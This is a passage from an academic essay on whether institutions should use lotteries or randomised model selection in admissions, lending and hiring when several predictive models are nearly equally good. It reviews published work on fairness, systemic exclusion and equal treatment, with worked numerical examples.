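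Jain and colleagues also tried selection rates of 10 and 50 per cent, which makes nine comparisons in all. The agreement lottery lost less utility than the draw near the cut-off in six, the same in two and more in one. It lost more with the decision tree at a 10 per cent selection rate, where it lost 4.9 points and the draw near the cut-off lost 1.2. The versions of the tree disagreed so much that the agreement lottery allocated 97 per cent of the places by chance.

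Such a lottery can leave most people with no chance. With the random forest and places for a quarter of the people, about 17 per cent were sure of a place, 15 per cent entered a draw with an average chance of just over one half, and the remaining 68 per cent had no chance.

The draw among outliers gave each person a much smaller chance, roughly 1.2 per cent with the random forest, because outliers made up about 20 per cent of the sample but would have received only 1 per cent of the places. The few whom the model would have selected gave up a guaranteed place for that chance. Utility fell by 0.4 points. For so few places to make that much difference, the people drawn must have been about 40 percentage points less likely to remain unemployed than the people they replaced. The figure is about 33 points for logistic regression and 23 for the decision tree. The models could apparently distinguish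 between these people quite well even though they were unlike the training data, which weakens the case for treating them all alike.

For all the designs, the measure of utility counts people who would have stayed unemployed without help, but it does not measure whether a training course would have got them into work sooner. This is the right measure if a person's claim to help depends on need. But if the claim depends on how much the person would benefit, the experiment does not show how much benefit is lost by using lotteries.

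### The probability of being among the best

In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) propose that if Ana is at least as good as Ben with probability ρ, a fair rule should treat her at least as well as him with probability at least ρ. When there are k places, each person's chance of getting one should equal the probability that they are truly among the k best.

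To apply the rule, the institution describes its beliefs about each person's merit as a probability distribution. It then draws one value from each distribution and gives the k places to the people with the highest values. People's chances of getting a place add up to k, because exactly k people get one.

Singh and colleagues use the example of two job applicants with grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. Suppose the employer thinks each person's true merit is normally distributed around their grade. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the applicant with the higher grade has about a 64 per cent probability of being better, and under their rule gets the job with that probability. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the probability is 92 per cent. A lottery in proportion to the grades would give that applicant a 51 per cent chance in both cases. Their rule depends only on the order of merit, so the employer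 does not have to say how much stronger one claim is than another, but does have to put a probability on every possible order.

If the employer knew everybody's merit exactly, there would be no lottery, and the better applicant would get the job however small the difference. Broome would still give the other applicant a chance, so the two approaches disagree about whether a slightly weaker claim deserves anything once the facts are known.

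They can also disagree about which kind of uncertainty counts. Suppose a university has one place, and its model predicts that Ana will complete the course with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.6. In one case, the model was trained on so many records that every retrained version ranks Ana first. In the other, it was trained on few records, and only 80 per cent of retrained versions rank her first. The table shows Ana's and Ben's chances, assuming that the versions reflect the university's uncertainty about the two probabilities and that, given those probabilities, the students' results are independent.

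| Ground of the chance | Many records: Ana / Ben | Few records: Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of claim, taken as the predicted probability | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Agreement between models | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% |
| Probable merit, if merit is the probability of completing | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% |
| Probable merit, if merit is actually completing | 65% / 35% | roughly 65% / 35% |

In the last row, the probability that Ana completes and Ben does not is 0.36, and the probability that Ben completes and Ana does not is 0.06. They have the same result with the remaining probability of 0.58, which is split equally between them. Ben has a chance here because of aleatoric uncertainty, which more records would not remove. A university that wanted to randomise only because of model uncertainty would have to define merit as the probability of completing. Singh and colleagues include both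 kinds of uncertainty and say that the institution should state openly what it means by merit and what it believes about applicants.

Their definition can favour a proposal that is worth less on average. Suppose one research proposal has a known value of 1, and another has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. The second is worth ten times as much on average, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of being the better proposal, so its chance of funding can be no higher than 1 per cent. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants to back long shots should define merit as the probability of an exceptional result.

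The example of minority applicants is more troubling. An employer knows that one majority applicant has a merit of 1. It also knows that one of ten minority applicants is very slightly better and that the other nine have no merit, but it can't tell the ten apart. Under the rule, each minority applicant has a 10 per cent chance and the majority applicant has none. The employer makes a bad appointment nine times out of ten, even though a good candidate is available. Singh and colleagues see an advantage here, because the employer has a strong reason to learn more about minority applicants. That may be a good incentive, but until the employer learns more, a well-qualified person has no chance of the job.

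An institution can apply the rule in part by choosing a level φ between 0 and 1. Each person must then have at least φ times the chance that the full rule would give them. If φ is 0.5, someone with a 36 per cent probability of being best must have at least an 18 per cent chance, and the institution can distribute the rest as it likes.

In tests on film ratings, the full rule reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent under the most extreme settings. Singh and colleagues also ran a paper recommendation system at a 2020 computer science conference. They randomly assigned users to an ordinary ranking, which 213 people used, or to one drawn according to the rule, which 248 used. Both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations, and the rule roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. No difference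 in users' behaviour was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate negative effect.

Randomness is also easy to justify in rankings of films and papers, because the system makes a new draw for each user, so a paper that is unlucky once will probably do better later. Singh and colleagues accept that a coin toss for a single job is fair only ex ante, since two equally good applicants still end up with different outcomes. But they think it is fairer than choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90.

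### Random lending and group balance

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, study loans, where the number of approvals need not be fixed in advance. The chance of approval rises smoothly with the predicted probability of repayment, h:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(h − γ)))

An applicant whose prediction h equals γ has an even chance of getting the loan, and β controls how steeply that chance rises with h. If γ is 0.5 and β is 10, applicants with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have chances of about 27 and 73 per cent. If β is 100, the first is almost certain to be refused and the second almost certain to get the loan.

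The lender chooses β and γ by comparing its own profit with the average welfare of two groups, such as men and women. In the German data, Gupta and colleagues score an applicant's welfare as +10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, and −1 for being refused a loan they would have repaid. Randomness can help for much the same reason as in Ali and colleagues' method, because mixing two thresholds that favour different groups can cancel the expected gap.

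Randomising is worth doing only if no single threshold offers an equally good combination of profit and equality. Gupta and colleagues argue that when the aim is to equalise the groups' welfare, randomness helps if the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default. For randomness to help when the aim is to raise the welfare of the worse-off group, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

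They tested the rules on 1,000 German credit applications and 98,859 records from the lender Home Credit. The table shows the results for the aim of equal welfare. Its scores measure how much of the range between the worst and best combinations of profit and equality is covered by the available rules on test data. The ideal score is 1.

| Data and type of rule | Fixed thresholds | Random rules |
|---|---|---|
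| German data, same rule for everyone | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| German data, separate rule for each group | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit, same rule for everyone | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Home Credit, separate rule for each group | 0.94 | 0.98 |

For the Rawlsian aim, the corresponding scores differed by no more than 0.01, so randomness made almost no difference.

The gains in the table depend on generous assumptions about defaults. Gupta and colleagues set the lender's loss from a default at 1 per cent of the loan in the German data and 0.1 per cent in the Home Credit data. Randomness brought no improvement in their test on invented credit data when the gain from a repaid loan was no larger than the loss from a default. A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan would therefore have little reason to expect randomness to help. Gupta and colleagues present the figures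 as illustrations and recommend that the people affected examine the trade-offs before anyone adopts a random rule.

Here, the size of an applicant's chance depends on the balance between groups. In one of the German policies, applicants from one group faced an almost fixed threshold, while for the other group the chance of a loan rose much more gradually with the predicted probability of repayment. Of two people with the same prediction, one could therefore get a nearly certain answer and the other a gamble, for reasons unrelated to their own claims. The formula also gives every applicant a chance above zero. With γ at 0.5 and β at 100, someone with a prediction of 0.3 has about two chances in a billion of getting the loan.

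## Whether model uncertainty is a reason to randomise

Ali and colleagues start from an institution that can't tell which of several models is best, whereas arguments for lotteries usually start from people whose claims are equal or nearly so. The institution could choose a model at random, but it could also pick one and keep using it, so anyone who favours randomising has to explain what is wrong with keeping to one model.

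### The lottery in training

If an institution picks one model, Ben's result already depends on a kind of draw. Training usually starts from a random seed and uses whichever records the developer happened to have, and Singh and Castillo note that variation in the data or the learning procedure can also make decisions arbitrary. The obvious objection is that this leaves Ben's result to an accident. But if fair treatment only requires that people have a chance, an institution that trains one model and applies it to everybody has already given them one.

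Suppose the university draws a single model for all its applicants, with the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for the grades model and 0.6 for the activities model. Before the draw, Ana's chance is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6, the same as with a fresh draw for each applicant. The table shows how the two procedures differ for applicants like Ana.

| | One draw, kept for good | Fresh draw for each application |
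|---|---|---|
| Chance before any draw | 40% | 40% |
| Average number admitted out of 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Usual range | 0 or 100 | 30 to 50 |
| Chance of at least one offer in five yearly applications | 40% | 92% |
| Chance left once the university has its model or models ready | 0 or 100% | 40% |

The third row concerns correlation. A single draw links the results of all 100 applicants, which matters to a university that must fill a fixed number of places or wants its error rates to balance between groups. It is harder to see why this should matter to Ana, since her own chances are the same either way.

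She has more reason to care whether the university keeps the same model from year to year. If it keeps one that refuses her, applying again is pointless unless her record improves. With a fresh draw each year, her chance of at least one offer over five years is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. This is a real advantage, but the university could provide much of it by retraining its model every year with a new seed. In that case, though, nobody would have set her chance or be able to tell her what it was.

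### When the chance has to exist

The last row of the table raises the harder question of what kind of chance an applicant has. Suppose the developer trains the model in January and Ben applies in June. By then the answer to his application is settled, although nobody knows it yet. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, distinguish epistemic chances, which depend on what people know, from objective chances, which exist in the process itself. In June, Ben still has an epistemic chance but no longer has an objective one.

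Hedden and Raghavan think that someone an algorithm screens out may still have had a chance earlier in the process. They compare such a person to a sports team that misses the playoffs but began the season with a chance of winning the championship. The comparison works for an applicant who took part while the result was open, but less well for Ben, because the draw was over before he applied.

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, reports a related dispute about coin tosses. Critics ask why, if equal chances are fair, we should not toss again before handing over the prize, since the first toss has made the chances unequal. Epstein and Segal answered in 1992 that chances need to be equal only at a relevant time, so one toss is enough. Their answer helps with a single prize, but it leaves open which time is relevant for a model an institution uses for years. If the relevant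 time is before training, the random seed is a sufficient lottery, but if it is when a person applies, anyone the model already in use would reject has no chance.

The later time seems more plausible, because a person can hardly have a claim to a place before applying. But this does not support a separate draw for each applicant, because the university could wait until applications close and then draw one model for the whole intake. Every applicant would still have a chance after applying.

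### What a draw costs in accuracy

Suppose an applicant will do well with probability q and the university admits her with probability p. The decision is right if it admits someone who would do well or refuses someone who would not, so the probability that it is right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a given q, this probability is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The university should admit her for certain if q is above one half and refuse her if q is below, which makes it right with probability max(q, 1 − q). If it sets her chance equal to q, it is right with probability q² + (1 − q)².

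| Probability of doing well, q | Best fixed decision is right | Draw with chance q is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The loss of accuracy is greatest at a probability of 0.75, where the draw is right 12.5 percentage points less often. A draw avoids this loss only for people whose odds are exactly even.

Drawing between two equally accurate models doesn't reduce accuracy on average, because the draw's expected accuracy is the average of theirs. But another rule may be more accurate than either model for the people on whom they disagree. Suppose there are as many students like Ana, whom the grades model admits, as like Ben, whom it refuses, and 60 per cent of each group do well. The grades model is correct for 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so it is correct for half of these students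 overall. The activities model, which makes the opposite decisions, is also correct for half, as is any draw between the two on average. Admitting everyone in both groups would be correct for 60 per cent, ten percentage points more than the draw. If the university has places for only half of these students, it can't admit them all, and the draw loses no accuracy.

Because the models are equally accurate, a draw between them can't be objected to on the grounds that it reduces accuracy. But equal accuracy is not a reason to prefer a draw, since using either model for every decision would be just as accurate.

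### Committing to mistakes

Jain and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on scarce resources, argue for randomising because of uncertainty. They argue that making fixed decisions treats the predictions as more certain than they are, and that committing to the resulting mistakes is unfair to the people the institution misjudges. In one American census dataset used to predict income, 95 per cent of people have the same recorded features as both a person with a high income and a person with a low income. Someone in such a group may look like a weak candidate only because of what happened to a few similar people.

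They also cite work on "leave-one-out unfairness", in which adding or removing one person's record from the training data changes the prediction about someone else. In these cases it does seem wrong to treat the prediction as a firm judgement of the person it is about.

An institution that uses a draw still commits to mistakes, however, because it acts on the result. The draw changes who suffers the mistakes and how many there are. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 40 per cent probability of doing well. A fixed rule refuses them all, including an expected 40 who are capable. If each applicant instead has a 40 per cent chance of a place, the university can expect to refuse 24 capable people and admit 24 who won't do well. Capable applicants gain from this draw, but the expected number of mistakes rises from 40 to 48.

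If each of 100 applicants has a 60 per cent chance of doing well, the fixed rule admits them all and refuses no capable applicant. A draw that admits each with a 60 per cent chance would, on average, wrongly refuse 24 of the 60 capable applicants. The argument about committing to mistakes therefore supports a draw only for people the institution would otherwise refuse, and among them a draw often admits more unsuitable candidates than capable ones.

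Jain and colleagues reply to the complaint that their lotteries sacrifice usefulness by arguing that the lost utility "may be illusory". An institution that maximises predicted utility ignores its uncertainty about the facts and about people's claims. A lottery with slightly lower predicted utility may fall within the bounds of that uncertainty, and so may not sacrifice any real utility.

This is convincing when the measured difference is tiny or the measure is poor. If a lender's records reflect past discrimination, for example, the borrowers it scores highest may not be the best. But uncertainty about a loss does not make the expected loss zero, and the true loss could be larger than measured. When the researchers checked their lotteries against what later happened to people in the Swiss unemployment data, the lotteries in the main comparison still did slightly worse than the model's selection.

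Jain and colleagues' later study of patients (2025) gives the reply less support than it first seems to. They calculate how many different selections would be equally useful. If 50 of 100 people are qualified and a model fills 25 places with 21 qualified people, about 2 × 10¹⁹ other lists would do just as well. But those lists make up only about one in 16,000 of all possible lists of 25 people, and a list drawn entirely at random would contain 12 or 13 qualified people on average. An institution that gave up the model's list would need better information to find another as good.

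Jain and colleagues (2024) also say that randomising outcomes in criminal justice would be unfair, because a court must assess each defendant separately and not in comparison with others. That would rule out randomising decisions about the COMPAS defendants on whom Ali and colleagues tested their method.

### Deciding as one would with full information

The claim that a random decision is more desirable for the people affected can be read as an appeal to what they would choose beforehand. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against relying on such choices. They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. Teresa can produce only one of two medicines and will give it to both children. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth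 1. The second leaves one child fully sighted and the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight.

| Medicine | If Adam is the lucky one | If Bill is the lucky one | Expected value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

A guardian who looked after only one child's interests, and knew no more than Teresa, would choose the risky medicine. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, which favours an option if it gives everyone a better prospect, Teresa should choose it too. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which child, Adam or Bill, would do better on the risky medicine, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. She can therefore work out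 that she would choose the equal medicine if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that it is irrational to choose anything else.

A bank would face the same choice if it could either make two small loans or draw lots for one large one. If it would rather make the two small loans than give the large one to either applicant, it should make them, even if both applicants would prefer the draw.

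The principle applies only if the same option is best in every case. Suppose the university has one place and wants the better student. With full information, it would admit Ana in some cases and Ben in others. Either decision would be better than a draw in the cases where it is right, but the principle does not tell the university which to make. The argument therefore does not rule out a lottery between them. However, the defence that both students would have agreed to the lottery loses most of its force if they would have agreed only out of ignorance.

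Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument also bears on the lottery in training. They say that if Teresa could easily find out whom a treatment would help, she couldn't justify it to the other child by pointing out that nobody had looked. A university with a trained model can find out at once what the model predicts for Ben, so it can't defend the result by saying that, as far as Ben knew, he had an even chance.

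Defenders of lotteries can reply that fairness depends on more than final welfare. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their principle allows this. They compare the risky medicine with one that is certain to give Adam full sight and Bill a severe impairment. Both leave one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, so if only final welfare matters, Teresa should be indifferent. If equal chances also matter, a full description of the result must include the worse-off child's even chance of full sight. The risky medicine is then better whichever child is lucky, and the principle requires Teresa to choose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take no side on whether equal chances matter, but note that if so, objective chances might contribute more to fairness than chances that merely reflect ignorance.

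Another reply appeals to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults who understood the risk and preferred the gamble, overruling them might seem disrespectful. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the decision about how to give out the medicine is Teresa's. They make an exception for someone acting as the agent of the people affected. A doctor, for example, may have good reason to follow the patients' own view of a risk. A bank or an admissions office is not usually the applicant's agent.

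The case for a lottery is therefore no stronger or weaker than it was after the argument about claims, because whether equal chances are fair in themselves does not depend on whether we know which model is best. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, address how to combine fairness before the event with an assessment of final outcomes.

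### Uncertainty about who would be disadvantaged

Uncertainty gives a more direct reason to randomise if the institution cares about balance between groups. Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, consider a decision-maker who assigns a probability to each possible model of the world. If the decision-maker cares only about useful decisions, the best rule is deterministic, and a draw can at most equal it. They then add a penalty for unfairness and choose the rule that maximises

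(1 − λ) · E[u] − λ · E[f],

where u is the usefulness of the decisions, f is the imbalance between groups, λ is the weight on fairness, and E is the average over the possible models. Balance here again means equal error rates in each group.

A simple case shows how a draw can help. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, the grades model puts capable rural applicants at a 20-point disadvantage and the activities model puts capable urban applicants at the same disadvantage. In the other, the disadvantages are reversed. If the university uses one model for everyone, there will be a 20-point gap, but it won't know which group the gap favours. If it instead picks a model at random for each applicant, with equal odds, the expected gap is zero under both possibilities.

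Dimitrakakis and colleagues say informally that the best rule becomes more random as uncertainty grows. They also prove that the only rule balanced under every possible model may be one that ignores people's features, even though a more useful balanced rule exists for each model separately. An institution that insisted on perfect balance under uncertainty could therefore end up giving everyone the same chance, whatever their qualifications. It can use the weight λ to accept some imbalance instead.

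They tested the approach on COMPAS, training on up to 6,000 records, and compared it with a rule that treats the average of the possible models as the truth. The two performed equally well when only accurate predictions mattered. As fairness received more weight, the rule that allowed for uncertainty did better. These results show the value of considering several models when setting a policy, but they do not separate out any benefit from randomising. Like Ali and colleagues' own method, the argument also concerns groups, so it gives Ana no assurance about the size of her chance.

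### Learning about people who are refused

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a lender starts with a cut-off that is too high and retrains its model on the loans it makes. Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training records. If every loan is repaid, there are no errors to correct, and the lender keeps refusing people below the cut-off who would have repaid. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a series of fixed rules updated in this way will probably never reach the best rule, even if the best rule is a fixed threshold.

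One example uses American credit scores between 300 and 820. A new bank breaks even if 70 per cent of borrowers repay. It lends to people above an initial cut-off, trains a model on the results and uses the model from then on. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were practically useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower cut-offs could lead to decisions close to the best possible.

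Their remedy is an "exploring" policy, which gives people of every kind some chance of a loan. The lender then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. If people of one kind had a one in ten chance of a loan, each repayment or default among them counts ten times. With enough data, the lender can work out how any other policy would have performed, and so approach the best one.

Suppose 10,000 applicants fall just below a bank's cut-off and 75 per cent of them would repay. If the bank lends to one in 20 of them at random, it makes 500 loans and sees about 375 repaid. It then has good evidence that it should lend to the rest. Without those loans, it would have no evidence about whether applicants just below the cut-off would repay.

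Of the arguments for randomising, this one depends most directly on model uncertainty, because the draw helps to reduce it. But it supports a different lottery from Ali and colleagues', which gives no chance to people whom every near-equal model rejects. Those may be the people the lender has no records about, so an exploring policy has to give them a chance too.

The chances also serve a different purpose, which is to help the bank learn. This benefits future applicants but not a person who loses the draw. Once the bank has learned enough, it no longer has a reason to randomise. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that chance is not strictly necessary, since accepting every nth applicant of a given kind would produce the same information. They also suggest a version that always lends to people whom the current model expects to repay, and gives only the others a random chance. This avoids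 refusing good applicants for the sake of an experiment, whereas the draw between near-equal models can refuse them.

They are more cautious about courts. Releasing people by coin toss would provide excellent data, but they call fully random decisions unethical or unacceptable in terms of utility. They say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about non-deterministic decisions.

### The same refusal everywhere

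The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue for randomising when many employers or lenders use the same model, because a person it misjudges may then be refused by all of them. A single refusal matters less if the applicant can try elsewhere. As Jain and colleagues explain, Creel and Hellman call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's own purposes, so choosing one of several equally good models is not arbitrary in their sense. They suggest drawing at random from models that are nearly equally good, so that decisions can differ.

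The systemic exclusion rate measures the problem. For n people and m decision-makers, let o_ij be 1 if decision-maker j accepts person i and 0 otherwise. The rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[o_ij = 0],

which is the share of people whom all m decision-makers refuse.

Suppose 100 people each apply to the same four employers, and each employer interviews 25 of them. If the employers use one shared model, the same 25 people get four interviews each and the other 75 get none. If each employer instead gives everybody an independent 25 per cent chance, each person's probability of four refusals is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent.

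| Interviews received | One shared model | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 32% |
| One | 0% | 42% |
| Two | 0% | 21% |
| Three | 0% | 5% |
| Four | 25% | less than 1% |
| Average per person | 1 | 1 |

The employers hold 100 interviews in both cases, but independent draws spread them over about 68 people. The draws have to be separate to have this effect. If all four employers used a single randomly drawn model, everyone could have the same chance beforehand, but 75 people would still get no interviews.

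The figure of 32 per cent assumes that everyone has the same chance, regardless of qualifications. With the same average chance, more people get nothing the more their chances depend on their qualifications. For example, if half the applicants have a 45 per cent chance with each employer and the other half have 5 per cent, the average is still 25 per cent, but about 45 per cent of people get nothing.

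In their 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues simulated decision-makers who each had a slightly noisy estimate of everyone's claim. They compared selecting the strongest claimants with a weighted lottery. The lottery substantially lowered the exclusion rate for all five distributions of claims they tried. A partial lottery, limited to people near the cut-off, also helped. With a quarter of applicants selected, normally distributed claims and more than two decision-makers, randomising reduced exclusion by more than 20 per cent while lowering expected usefulness by 2 per cent.

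The simulation starts from a situation that suits lotteries. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the decision-makers agreed closely and excluded mostly the same people. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery is sure to help, in expectation, only if exclusion is high enough to begin with. If four employers each preferred a different quarter of the applicants, nobody would be excluded, but independent draws would exclude 32 per cent of applicants.

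### Interviews, jobs and real applicants

Hedden and Raghavan object that a shared model doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs. Suppose four employers have ten jobs each and 100 people apply. If they all use the same ranking, the first employer hires the top ten, the second hires the next ten, and so on. Forty people get jobs and 60 don't, and the numbers are the same if every employer uses a different model or draws lots. The interviews in the table can be spread more widely because one person can get four interviews without needing them all, whereas a person normally takes only one job.

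Creel has argued in later work that people whom such a system excludes could reasonably reject it if an easily adopted alternative would do more than shift the exclusion to somebody else. On Hedden and Raghavan's account, a lottery for jobs fails that test because it only changes who is excluded. They accept that an interview may bring practice or confidence, but doubt that it is worth much to someone who never gets an offer. The number of loans, however, is not fixed, so more people can get credit if different lenders approve different people.

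They also doubt that giving more people an intermediate chance is always fairer. Suppose two applicants ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. A fixed decision gives them 1 and 0, which is closer to those chances than the 0.5 each would get from an even draw. This is a good reply to the claim that fairness improves whenever more people have some chance, but it does not count against a draw that gives applicants roughly the chances they ought to have.

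A shared model might still leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent model would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They add that even if employers use different models, a person whom every employer ranks second can keep missing out. That is true, but it compares a shared model with several fixed ones. New random draws each year would break the pattern, whereas using several fixed models might not.

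*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that all used the same supplier, pymetrics, which scores people on online games. Its models recommended rejecting about 42 per cent of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for rejection every time, compared with the roughly 3 per cent expected if the decisions had been independent. Among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4 per cent, again more than independence would predict.

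They compared this with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. There, the rate of complete rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues think the difference may be a distinctive feature of centralised assessment. But the earlier researchers designed their applications to be about equally appealing, while real applicants vary in ability. Some of the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore reflect differences between people that any employer would notice.

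They then had the supplier's models score a sample of applicants for positions they hadn't applied for. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. If people applied only to positions linked to those they had sought, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. These models were deterministic, so differences between employers had already given everyone some prospect of success, though some people would have to apply much more widely to find it.

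Drawing from near-equal models would probably help fewer people than the example with four employers suggests, because such models tend to agree. Suppose two of them agree on 95 per cent of people, as in Jain and colleagues' patient data. If each model selects 25 per cent of people, the second adds only about 2.5 per cent whom the first left out. Four employers drawing separately from such models would select at most 32.5 per cent of applicants between them, leaving at least 67.5 per cent with nothing, compared with 75 per cent under one shared model. To bring the share left with nothing close to the example's 32 per cent, the employers would have to give a chance to many people whom none of the near-equal models selects.

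## Equal treatment and the alternatives to a draw

Separate draws can give applicants with identical files different decisions, as with Ben and his double. Ali accepts this, but replies that a fixed model may refuse the same ambiguous people every time. That reply may not satisfy Ben if his double gets a place and he doesn't.

### Same outcome or same probability

Equal treatment could mean that people with the same relevant features get the same outcome, or that they have the same probability of each outcome. A fixed model meets both standards for Ben and his double because it gives them the same answer, while separate draws meet only the second.

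Equal outcomes may be impossible when the two compete for one place, but a bank with enough money for both can't give Ben that explanation. It might say that the two applicants probably differ in ways their files don't record, but it doesn't know which is the better risk, so the difference gives it no reason to favour either.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the standard of equal probability into a mathematical condition. They start with a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if the two are alike for the purposes of the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

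D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart their probabilities are. With only two outcomes, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two people's chances. If Ana has a 40 per cent chance of a place, someone at a distance of 0.05 from her must have a chance between 35 and 45 per cent.

A hard threshold breaks this condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two applicants score 0.499 and 0.501, a distance of 0.002. Their chances are 0 and 1, which is 500 times the difference the condition allows.

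Drawing from a few models makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. If the university uses the grades model with probability 0.4 and the activities model with probability 0.6, crossing one model's boundary still changes an applicant's chance by 40 or 60 percentage points. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that any finite set of fixed rules has this problem if people's features can vary continuously. If an institution draws one of K rules with equal probability, some pair of almost identical people will have at least a 1/K chance of being treated differently. This minimum is 1/2 with two models and 1/100 with a hundred, which may be tolerable.

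The condition does not guarantee anyone a chance, because a rule that refuses everybody satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful rule among those that meet it. They also suggest a stricter measure based on ratios, under which one person's probability of an outcome can be at most e^d times another's. If Ana has a 40 per cent chance, someone at a distance of 1 must then have at least about 15 per cent. If anyone has a positive chance, everyone must, so this version would then give some chance even to applicants whom every near-equal model rejects.

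The approach depends on how the institution measures distance, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. For Ana and Ben, choosing a measure would raise the original question again, because the two models differ in how much weight they give to grades and activities.

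### Sharing random numbers

An institution can hold a draw by giving each applicant a random number between 0 and 1 and approving the application if the number is below the applicant's chance of approval. It can also assign one number to each distinct file instead of each applicant. Ben and his double then always get the same result, though each still had a chance beforehand.

Wu and colleagues compare several ways of fixing the numbers in advance. The table shows each one applied to two people with identical files and even chances, two people at a distance of 0.02 with chances of 50 and 52 per cent, and 100 people with very different files and even chances.

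| How the institution assigns numbers | Identical pair get different results | Similar pair get different results | Approvals among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each person | 50% | 50% | Usually 40 to 60 |
| One for each distinct file | 0% | 50% | Usually 40 to 60 |
| Usually the same for similar files | 0% | 3% | Usually 40 to 60 |
| One for everybody | 0% | 2% | 0 or 100 |

If each distinct file gets its own number, Ben and his double receive the same decision, but a third applicant whose file differs in some trivial detail may not. Wu and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can treat similar people almost as differently as a coin toss would. Using a single number for everybody is the best way to treat similar people alike, and it never refuses someone while approving a person with a smaller chance of approval. But it makes the total number of approvals very unpredictable.

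Wu and colleagues' own method is the compromise in the third row. It uses a function that is more likely to give two files the same number the more alike they are. The pair at a distance of 0.02 share a number 98 per cent of the time. When they don't, their results differ about half the time. This adds only one percentage point to the 2 per cent of cases in which their unequal chances make different results unavoidable.

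So an institution can largely meet the objection about identical files and still use a draw, but applicants' results would no longer be independent. Ali and colleagues rely on separate draws to keep each group's actual error rate close to the expected one, and shared numbers would make the balance between groups less reliable in any particular year.

### Giving a reason

Suppose the university uses the grades model when an applicant's random number is below 0.4 and the activities model otherwise. Ben's number is 0.31, so the university uses the grades model and refuses him. If it has kept a record, it can tell him how it reached the decision, including that he had a 60 per cent chance of admission. But the record contains no fact about Ben that explains why he lost and his double won.

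A fixed grades model would reject Ben for a more familiar reason, that his grades were too low. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because an equally accurate model would have admitted him with the same grades. Ganesh and colleagues report that models with nearly equal accuracy often differ in which features mattered, and that advice on how to change one model's decision often fails with another.

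A draw exposes this difficulty. Suppose the university draws the activities model and rejects Cara, who has good references but poor grades and activities. It might advise her to improve her activities. If the probabilities are the same next year, following that advice would give her only a 60 per cent chance of admission, because she would still fail under the grades model. It would be more useful to tell her how to qualify under every model the university might draw.

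### Hearing an appeal

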